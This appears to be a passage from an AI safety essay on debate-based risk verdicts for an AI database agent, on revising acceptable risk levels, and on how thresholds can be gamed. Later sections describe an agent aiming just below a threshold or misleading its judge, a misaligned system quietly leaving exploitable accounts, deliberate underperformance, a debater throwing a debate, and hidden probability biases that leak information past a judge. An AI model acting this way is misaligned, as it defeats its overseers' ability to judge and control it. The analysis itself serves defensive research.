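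A knockout on quality also makes false passes more dangerous. Suppose ten proposals are safe enough and ten are too risky, and the judge passes 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. If the company chooses at random among the passes, it picks a risky proposal about 10% of the time. But if every risky proposal is faster than every safe one, a risky proposal wins the knockout whenever at least one passes, which happens about 65% of the time. If the company holds a second, independent risk debate on each winner and moves to the next proposal when it fails, the chance of picking a risky proposal falls to about 10%.

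The company can fix the trade-off by having the debaters in the second stage argue about overall value, including remaining risk. The judge then has to weigh risk against benefit, but only for two proposals at a time. The company could also lower the risk threshold. With B near 1, ignoring differences in risk below t loses at most about 100t in value. That is 1, the whole benefit of a proposal, at the break-even threshold of 1%, but only 0.1 at a threshold of 0.1%. The lower threshold makes the knockout on quality much safer, but it also blocks more proposals that are worth their risk.

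## What happens when the acceptable level is revised?

Suppose the company debates 1,000 of the agent's proposals at an acceptable level of 1%, 900 pass, and it then cuts the level to 0.1%. The 100 failures still stand, because a risk above 1% is also above 0.1%. But any of the 900 passes could have a risk of 0.9% or 0.001%, so the company has to debate them all again. If it had raised the level to 2% instead, the passes would have stood and only the 100 failures would have needed a new debate.

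A verdict that carries over in this way is at least as likely to be right as before. If the judge wrongly passed a risk of 1.2% at the old level, the pass is correct at 2%. But a verdict applies only to the conditions at the time of the debate. If customers have started using the index since then, the old pass is out of date at any level, and an old rating would be too.

### Repeating debates or rating everything first

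The company could have held five debates on every proposal at the outset, 5,000 in all, which is enough to narrow each risk by bisection to a range whose top is about one and a half times its bottom. Holding one debate on each takes 1,000, and the first tightening adds 900. Each further tightening adds at most 900 more, so the total is at most 4,600 after four tightenings and 5,500 after five. Holding all five debates at the outset therefore takes fewer debates only if the level is tightened at least five times.

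It may take longer than that, because proposals that fail at one new level don't need a debate at the next. If a tenth of the remaining proposals fail each time, the repeats overtake the fuller record at the sixth tightening. If half fail each time, the total never reaches 2,800.

These figures assume that every debate takes the same resources, but immediate follow-up debates about the same proposal take fewer. Suppose the company immediately holds four extra debates on each proposal that passes, and each uses half the resources of a first debate. The fuller record then uses the equivalent of 2,800 first debates and saves resources overall from the third tightening onward.

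It can take decades to tighten a level even three times. *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value* (Ruckart, Jones and colleagues, 2021) lists the levels that US health officials have used to interpret children's blood tests for lead. The level was 60 micrograms per decilitre in 1960, then 40, 30, 25, 10, 5 and, since 2021, 3.5. The third cut came in 1985, 25 years after 1960, and the fifth came in 2012, after 52 years.

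The drawback of waiting is that the repeats all fall due at once. At ten minutes each, 900 debates take a judge 150 hours. Until the judge finishes, the company has to block the proposals or keep relying on passes at the old level. It can reduce the work by repeating only the debates about changes it still wants to make.

The company also can't tell from its old verdicts how many proposals the stricter level would block, which it would want to know before choosing that level. It could randomly pick 100 of the 900 proposals that passed and debate each one at 0.1%. If 30 fail, about 30% of all 900 would fail, give or take nine percentage points.

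### When the record holds a number

A blood test for lead gives a number, so doctors who kept the results didn't need new blood samples to apply the 2021 revision. They could look for children with results between 3.5 and 5 micrograms per deciliter, for whom the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had not previously recommended follow-up. Public health departments can do the same on a larger scale where they hold the results. Washington State requires laboratories to report every blood lead result, according to *Investigating aluminum cookpots as a source of lead exposure*.

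A summary that uses only the old level is much less helpful. *Caring for resettled refugee children in the United States* cites a study of about 27,000 refugee children, of whom 19% had levels above 5. At least 19% were also above 3.5, but nobody can work out the actual share from that figure.

Different authorities can also use different levels at the same time. *Blood lead levels in children and soil lead contamination* gives German reference values for children aged 3 to 10 that are equivalent to 1.9 micrograms per decilitre for girls and 2.2 for boys. A girl with a level of 3 is above the German value but below the American one. A doctor needs her measured level to apply the German value, because knowing only that she passed the American test isn't enough to tell whether she is above it.

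The number has to be precise enough to compare with the new level, though. When CDC lowered its value from 5 to 3.5 micrograms per decilitre, US laboratories could pass the federal proficiency test with errors of up to 4 micrograms per decilitre at low levels, much more than the size of the change. Ruckart and colleagues say laboratory methods are precise enough to measure 3.5, but that the lower value might strengthen the case for a stricter proficiency test. Some laboratories might also have to lower their reporting limits. A laboratory that reports only that a result is below its limit is giving a threshold verdict, and the doctor can't apply a stricter level without the original reading.

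### Changes to the question itself

CDC changed the level and kept measuring the same thing. AI developers have also revised other parts of their rules, and a rating doesn't always help with those revisions.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this rule a binary trigger, because reaching a capability threshold would stop training unless the company could be certain of safety. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now commits to delaying development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors.

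Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite, including slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone. It also found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high.

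If a developer changes only what it will do when a model crosses a threshold, its old verdicts on whether models have crossed it are still valid. Changing the definition of the threshold is more disruptive. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the rate of AI progress. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that this means the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. So even a precise rating of researchers' productivity wouldn't settle whether a model had crossed the threshold.

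Version 3.4 changed the definition again in July. Anthropic doesn't count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors offset this and overall progress stays constant. The policy also lets Anthropic base a verdict on progress it expects but hasn't yet observed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that in November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true because they answer different questions. Anyone reusing such verdicts needs a record of the exact question as well as the answer.

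Other developers are revising their thresholds too. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI ready to give up superintelligence if humanity cannot control it* (2026) quotes a November proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to limit how much smarter than people AI may become. These limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety measures grows. If the limits only loosened, old passes would remain valid, and developers would have to reassess only the failures.

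### When nobody can repeat the debate

If the agent has already deleted the index, a new debate can't prevent the damage, but it may still be worth holding if the risk continues. For example, if the company gave the agent permanent permission to delete indexes, it can withdraw that permission when the agent's risk turns out to be 0.5%.

The evidence may also be gone, because the server has reset its usage counters or the company has deleted the logs and the test copy of the database. Alice and Bob can then argue only from what they said last time. If v is the chance that a particular version of the agent makes a serious mistake, the company can't run new rehearsals after it has retired that version. Anthropic has had a related problem with laboratory studies of biological risk, which take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

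Training is harder to undo. An agent that earned the same reward for every risk below 1% may have learned to write proposals with risks around 0.8%. The company can debate the agent's old proposals again at 0.1%, but the agent will keep writing similar ones until the company retrains it. Retraining may start slowly because few proposals will pass. If the company had stored ratings, it could have calculated new rewards for the old proposals without more debates, but it would still have had to retrain the agent.

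### Preparing for an unknown level

A company that can't repeat its debates may want a figure that will still be useful if it later adopts a different acceptable level. Statisticians have worked out how to judge such a figure.

Let x be the recorded chance of damage and t the future level. Measure gains and losses in units that make B + H equal to 1. Since t = B/(B + H), the benefit B is then t and the loss H is 1 − t. The company allows a deletion if x is below t. Compared with someone who knows in advance whether damage will happen, it loses 1 − t when it allows a deletion that causes damage, and t when it blocks a harmless one. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average loss is

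∫ₓ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − x)²/2 if damage would happen, and

∫₀ˣ t dt = x²/2 if it wouldn't.

This is half the Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy that squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting damage as 1 and no damage as 0.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they believe. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that his method of comparing forecasters includes every proper scoring rule, as well as every simple choice between two actions. The philosopher Levinstein explains that averaging the losses from all the decisions people might base on a probability produces a proper scoring rule. Each rule weights the possible thresholds differently. The Brier score weights them equally, while the logarithmic score gives a threshold t a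 weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 250 times as much at 0.1% as at 50%.

A threshold debate at 1% tests only whether the risk is above or below 1%. If the company records 0.9% and the true risk is 0.3%, the mistake matters only if the new level falls between 0.3% and 0.9%. A company that is sure its level will stay between 0.1% and 1% therefore needs precise figures only within that range.

If the company has no idea where the level will be, it needs a stronger guarantee. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts for people whose gains and losses the forecaster doesn't know. It measures regret, which is how much worse a person does by following the forecasts than by using, every time, the single forecast that would have worked best in hindsight. For the company, using that single forecast means always allowing or always blocking.

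Good performance on one scoring rule doesn't guarantee low regret for everyone. Suppose nearly all risks are above 1%, and a forecaster is very good at telling 5% risks from 50% risks but reports 0.9% whenever the risk is 1.1%. Its Brier score may be excellent, because the difference between 0.9% and 1.1% hardly affects the score. But a company with a threshold of 1% gains nothing from the forecaster's skill at higher risks, since it would block those deletions anyway. It also wrongly allows every deletion with a risk of 1.1%.

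Kleinberg and colleagues define the U-calibration error as the largest total regret under any bounded scoring rule. They prove that everyone's average regret shrinks towards zero if and only if this error grows more slowly than the number of forecasts. Their algorithm keeps the error to at most a constant multiple of the square root of that number, so with 100 times as many forecasts, the limit on average regret falls to a tenth. Forecasts can meet the condition for shrinking regret without being fully calibrated. Full calibration, where events forecast at 1% happen 1% of the time, takes longer to achieve.

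The company would struggle to check whether its figures meet the condition, because damage is so rare. To confirm a rating of 0.1% with 95% confidence, it would need about 3,000 deletions with no damage.

### Learning from old verdicts

Before setting a new level, the company may want to study what makes a proposal risky, such as whether changes that affect more servers are more dangerous. Verdicts are an inefficient record for this purpose because they show only whether each proposal's risk was above or below the old level.

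Suppose the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve across proposals and has a linear relation with the number of servers. If the company divides the proposals at the median risk, the correlation with the number of servers falls to √(2/π), or about 80%, of what it would be with ratings. The information about the relation depends on the square of the correlation, so the company keeps 2/π, or about 64%, and 1,000 verdicts give about as much information as 640 ratings. *Methodological Considerations in the Recruitment and Analysis of Schizotypy Samples*, which discusses the same practice in psychology, cites a similar loss, equivalent to a third of the data.

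The loss is larger when most proposals get the same verdict. If a share p passes, the company keeps

φ(c)²/(p(1 − p))

of the information, where c is the cut-off in standard deviations from the mean and φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve there. With 900 passes out of 1,000, this is 34%, and with 990 passes it is only 7%.

With only two groups, the company also can't detect a curve. Repair costs might stay flat up to a risk of 0.5% and then climb steeply, but the company would see only two averages. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* makes this point about medical data. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, accepts that doctors need categories to make decisions but says that statistical analysis doesn't require them. Researchers can therefore keep the measurement and apply the cut-off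 only when someone has to decide. The company can do this only if it obtained a rating, but if it uses a second debate to split each half at its own median, it keeps 86% of the information, and a third round raises this to 95%.

### Cheaper ways to prepare

The simplest precaution is to keep the transcript, the evidence and the model. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work, mainly to look for security threats and misconduct. Such logs could also help anyone who has to repeat a debate. The company in the example could save the usage counters and a copy of the database from the day of each debate, but it may not be allowed to keep the copy for long if it contains customers' data.

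An old transcript may contain a useful figure. Suppose Alice once argued that the risk was at most 0.05%, and Bob didn't object. The company shouldn't treat this as a pass at 0.1%, because Bob had no reason to dispute the figure if the actual risk could be ten times higher and still be below 1%. But the company can ask Bob whether he wants to challenge the figure now, and hold a new debate only if he does.

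The company can also ask about a second threshold straight away. If that takes 40% as much work as a new debate later, it is worth doing when the chance of a revision to that level is above 40%. If a later debate would be impossible, a smaller chance may be enough. A second verdict can help even if the company guesses the new level wrong. Suppose 600 of the 900 passes also pass at 0.1%, and the new level turns out to be 0.3%. Those 600 pass at 0.3% too, so only the other 300 need another debate.

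Some revisions are easier to predict than others. CDC's reference value for blood lead is the level that 2.5% of young children in the US reach or exceed, and in 2012 an advisory committee recommended that CDC update it every four years from national surveys. Lead levels had been falling for decades, so anyone keeping records could have expected a lower value, although CDC took nine years to adopt one.

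Once the company knows the new level, it can start with rough ratings and debate only the proposals close to that level. Suppose a rough rating takes a tenth of the resources of a debate and is right to within a factor of three. For a new level of 0.1%, the company can accept proposals rated below about 0.03% and block those rated above 0.3%. If that leaves 250 of the 900 passes to debate, rating all 900 takes the resources of 90 debates, so the total is equivalent to 340 debates instead of 900. The remaining 250 will be the hardest to judge, but the company would have had to debate them anyway. It should also debate a random sample of the proposals it accepted on a rough rating. If it debates 50 and all of them pass, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the proposals accepted this way are above the new level.

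Doctors test for lead in a similar order. Lead in a child's surroundings can easily contaminate a skin-prick test, so the CDC recommends confirming high results, and a sample from a vein is less prone to this error. Anthropic did something comparable as its models approached a threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed that threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a detailed report on sabotage risk for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

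## Is one fixed question easier to game than a rating?

An agent that knows the acceptable level of risk can aim just below it. If the level is 1%, a proposal with a risk of 1.2% earns nothing. Making it look 0.2 percentage points safer earns the full reward, whether the agent reduces the risk or misleads the judge. If the reward instead fell steadily from 1 at no risk to 0 at a rated risk of 2%, the same change would earn only a tenth of the full reward.

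A rating gives the agent a reason to mislead the judge about every proposal, while a fixed question does so mainly when the risk is close to the threshold. If the threshold is 1%, an agent whose proposal has a risk of 0.1% gains nothing by making it look like 0.01%, but under a rating it would gain a better score.

### Cars that gained weight

For decades, Japan's fuel-economy rules have required fewer kilometres per litre from heavier cars, with the requirement dropping at visible weight thresholds. Under the older of two recent schedules, it dropped from 13 to 10.5 kilometres per litre at 1,520 kilograms. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, sorted the models on sale from 2001 to 2008 into 10-kilogram bands. The band at 1,520 kilograms had 3.75 times as many models as the rest of the data would predict, and across all the thresholds the ratio ranged from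 2.1 to 8.5. When the government moved the thresholds in 2009, the clusters of models moved to the new ones.

Ito and Sallee estimate that about a tenth of Japanese models had gained weight because of the rule, by 110 kilograms on average. This worked against the rule's purpose, since heavier cars burn more fuel. Heavier cars are also more dangerous to other people on the road, and Ito and Sallee roughly estimate that harm at $1 billion a year.

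These carmakers bunched on weight, which only determined the requirement a car had to meet. The database agent could similarly present routine changes as emergencies if the company accepted a 2% risk for emergency repairs but only 1% for routine changes. A subsidy that began in 2009 is closer to a plain threshold on risk. Buyers received about $1,000 if a model met the new standard for its weight, and carmakers usually redesigned qualifying models to land just above the cut-off.

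A smooth schedule wouldn't have removed the incentive. Since 2012, American rules have set a requirement that falls gradually as the area between a car's wheels grows. In Ito and Sallee's theory, a sloping schedule rewards carmakers for enlarging any car a little, while a stepped one rewards extra weight only if it takes a car over a line. The steps also make the distortion easy to see in the data. The company could look for the same distortion in its agent's proposals, but only if it rated at least a sample of those that passed.

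### Freedom inside the line

Very different proposals can pass the same threshold, and the agent is free to choose any of them. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) describes how a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from its developers', could use this freedom. Suppose researchers ask an AI system which experiments to run next. Each piece of advice is sound, but the system consistently fails to mention problems that the researchers have overlooked. It does well on every request while pursuing its own aim across many of them.

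The database agent could do this too. Suppose each of its changes has a risk far below 1%, but whenever it has a choice, it picks the version that leaves an old user account active. One leftover account does little harm, and every verdict is correct, but after 200 changes the leftover accounts give an attacker many ways in.

A rating would narrow the agent's choice among versions of a change, but not eliminate it. Suppose 1,000 versions of each change would pass at 1%. The agent's choice among them can carry log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information, which makes about 2,000 bits over 200 changes. If the company rewarded the best rating and only 50 versions came close to it, each choice could still carry about 5.6 bits, or about 1,100 in total. Some choice remains because versions can differ in details that don't affect risk, such as variable names.

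Pfau and Irving would rather make the agent choose unpredictably among the good answers. They propose a game:

1. Bob chooses a test that labels some outputs "evil", and keeps it secret.
2. Alice chooses an output.
3. If the test doesn't label her output evil, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a similar output that scores well and that the test doesn't label evil.

Alice can't tailor her output to a test she hasn't seen, so with unlimited computing power, her best strategy is to pick at random among all the high-scoring outputs. If every bad output has a good one near it that scores about as well, then at least half of her outputs are good. To make the game practical, Bob could use only tests that a short prompt can describe, which would rule out pointless variation such as renaming variables.

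Half is a weak guarantee, and Pfau and Irving present it as a starting point. One commenter objected that Bob could reverse his tests and label harmless outputs evil, which would push a well-behaved Alice into doing harm half the time. The reply was that Bob would prefer narrow tests, most of them unrelated to safety. Pfau and Irving suggest an experiment that could help settle this, which is to train a model to write code with security holes and see whether the game removes the habit. AISI still lists the problem as open. One of its questions is how to stop a system from deliberately underperforming so that its overseers leave it more freedom.

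### Honest answers to one question and to several

Economists have studied a different kind of gaming, in surveys that ask what people would pay for something. *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions* (Carson and Groves, 2007) applies standard economic theory to the answers. Suppose a government asks whether people would accept a $50 tax for cleaner air. Honesty is the best strategy if people believe that their answers could affect the decision, that everyone would have to pay if the tax passed, and that the answers affect nothing else. Saying yes would then benefit someone who values the cleaner air at $80 but hurt someone who values it at $20.

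If the government instead asks who would donate $50, anyone who wants cleaner air should say yes, because that makes the programme more likely and they can decide later not to pay. In a later commentary, *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* (2011), Carson and Groves point out that surveys do overstate donations, while polls taken shortly before a referendum predict the vote well.

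One yes-or-no answer reveals little, so researchers often add a second question, with a higher price after a yes and a lower one after a no. The second answer narrows the range for each person's value, as bisection does, but it also gives people a reason to be less honest. Someone who would pay $120 may agree to $50 and then refuse $100, because the first question suggested that the government could supply the programme for $50. Carson and Groves cite an experiment in which linking two decisions changed people's answers to a question about only one of them.

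Gibbard and Satterthwaite independently proved a related theorem in the 1970s. When a group chooses among three or more outcomes, no rule that gives several people a say can guarantee that honesty is everyone's best strategy, whatever their preferences.

*Truth in Consequentiality* sets out conditions under which people still do best to answer a series of yes-or-no questions honestly. Its field experiment suggests that people can answer honestly if they see more than a weak chance of influencing policy. One way to separate the questions is to draw one at random and act only on that answer, although Carson and Groves doubt that survey respondents would believe this. They also cite experiments in which people made mistakes even when honesty was in their interest.

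### When one debate decides the next question

Unlike people taking a survey, debaters have rewards set by the company and an opponent who can dispute what they say. The company therefore doesn't need a rule that works for every possible preference, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out honest ratings. But linked questions can still cause problems.

In the earlier bisection with v at 0.3%, the company asked about 0.1%, 3.2%, 0.56%, 0.24% and 0.37%. Suppose Alice always argues "below", Bob always argues "above", and each earns 1 point for every debate won. With a perfect judge, Bob wins at 0.1% and 0.24% and earns 2 points. If he deliberately loses the first debate, the company concludes that v is below 0.1% and asks about 0.0032%, 0.018%, 0.042% and 0.065%. The true risk is above all of these levels, so Bob wins all four debates and earns 4 points. The company then records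 a risk between 0.065% and 0.1%, less than a third of the true risk.

Basing the reward on just one of the five debates, chosen at random, wouldn't solve this, because Bob's share of wins would still rise from 40% to 80%. Random selection works only if the company fixes its list of questions before the first debate, which it could do, but it would then have to hold more debates. It could also use a separate copy of Bob for each debate and reward each copy only for its own debate, though the copies might still cooperate.

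Claim and challenge avoids the problem because it involves at most one debate. So does a single threshold debate, as long as the company doesn't use the verdict to choose another question for the same debaters. The problem therefore affects only ratings built from linked debates.

### Winning honestly with a hidden aim

A debater can also win honestly and still influence what else the judge learns. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater must show that a bridge is unsafe, which it is. The debater can choose true evidence that also suggests the owners neglected maintenance, a question nobody has asked the judge to settle. The judge then reaches the right verdict but may also form a view about who is to blame.

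In the model, Alice can put small biases into her stated probabilities without losing a challenge. Suppose she wants to reveal whether some hidden fact is true. She raises each probability by a small amount Δ if it is, and lowers each one by Δ if it isn't. The answers the debaters draw from these probabilities then lean slightly one way, and a reader who knows her scheme can eventually tell which. Over T rounds, the information she passes on grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, and so at least linearly with the number of rounds, until little about the fact remains hidden.

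When the true probabilities are near 50%, each round reveals about 2.9Δ² bits, which can be tiny. Holland and colleagues prove that, in the easiest case, where errors don't build up from step to step, Alice's chance of winning hardly changes if Δ is below 1/2,400. At that size she would need about two million rounds to reveal one bit. But real debates are unlikely to have such strict tolerances. If Alice could state 60% or 40% instead of 50% without losing a challenge, a reader could tell which way she was leaning with 95% confidence after about 65 rounds.

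As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's average bias over the last W rounds as well as her latest probability. Chance errors partly cancel in an average, so the judge can detect a steady bias that is smaller by a factor of √W, or ten times smaller with a window of 100 rounds. Alice would then need 100 times as many rounds to pass on the same information, because the information passed in each round depends on the square of the bias. The judge has to sample all 100 rounds and take twice as many samples for each, which makes 200 times as many in total. If Alice keeps up a bias large enough for the check to catch, she wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim wins at least three in five.

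The check tests for bias in one direction, so Alice could raise some probabilities and lower others in a pattern that her reader knows, and her average bias would stay close to zero. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they study, not to hide the rest of the transcript from the judge.

This is a reason for the company to ask less. Five debates of equal length give Alice five times as many rounds as one, so she can pass on up to five times as much information this way. Claim and challenge again needs only one debate, although a precise claim may make it longer. Shorter debates would help less against selection like that in the bridge example, where one well-chosen fact about maintenance could reveal more than thousands of tiny biases. Holland and colleagues also suggest restricting who can read the transcript. A manager who sees only the verdict learns at most one bit,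 compared with 6.6 bits from a rating that picks one of 100 intervals.

### Who sets the level

Whoever sets the threshold and words the question can decide the result in advance. A team that has already seen the evidence could set the threshold just above the likely risk. A full rating protects against this, but it can still be gamed through the wording. If the question covers damage within 30 days, the agent could schedule the dangerous step for day 31, and a rating of the same quantity would also miss that damage. The company should therefore have someone who gains nothing from an approval set the threshold and word the question before the agent writes its proposal.

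The level also shouldn't depend on the agent's own results. Japan's government sets each new fuel-economy target for a weight class a percentage above the best conventional car already on sale in that class. This may give the maker of that car a reason to hold back an improvement until the government has set the target. If the company tightened the level whenever most proposals passed, an agent that plans ahead would have a similar reason to keep its risks near 1%.

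### Keeping the level secret

The agent can't aim as precisely for a threshold it doesn't know. Suppose it knows only that the threshold t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5% and 1.5%. A risk of 0.9% then passes 60% of the time, and a risk of 0.5% always passes. The agent has a reason to reduce its risks to 0.5%, but still no reason to go lower. Alice and Bob need to know t to argue about it, so the company can keep it secret only until the agent submits its proposal.

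An agent that knows the risks of its own proposals can find a fixed secret level t by bisection, just as the company uses known levels to find v. With an error-free judge, seven proposals narrow a range of one percentage point to less than 0.01 points. To keep the level secret, the company would have to draw a new one for each proposal. Changing the level occasionally and announcing the change, as Japan did, only moves the cluster to the new level.

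Random levels block some proposals that the company would want and allow some that it wouldn't. If allowing a proposal with risk v is worth 1 − 100v, a proposal with a risk of 0.75% is worth 0.25, but random levels block it a quarter of the time. The company therefore loses about 0.06 on average, the largest average loss at any level of risk in this example.

The people waiting for the decision may be worse affected. Engineers can't tell in advance whether their change will go ahead or how much safety work it needs. One team could fail with a risk of 0.7% while another passes with 1.2%, and the first would have good reason to complain. A government that kept its limits secret would leave every firm it regulates in the same position.

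The company can avoid most of this by publishing 1% as the level for approving changes and drawing random levels only for the agent's training rewards. Engineers would then know which level they have to meet, and no project would depend on a random draw.
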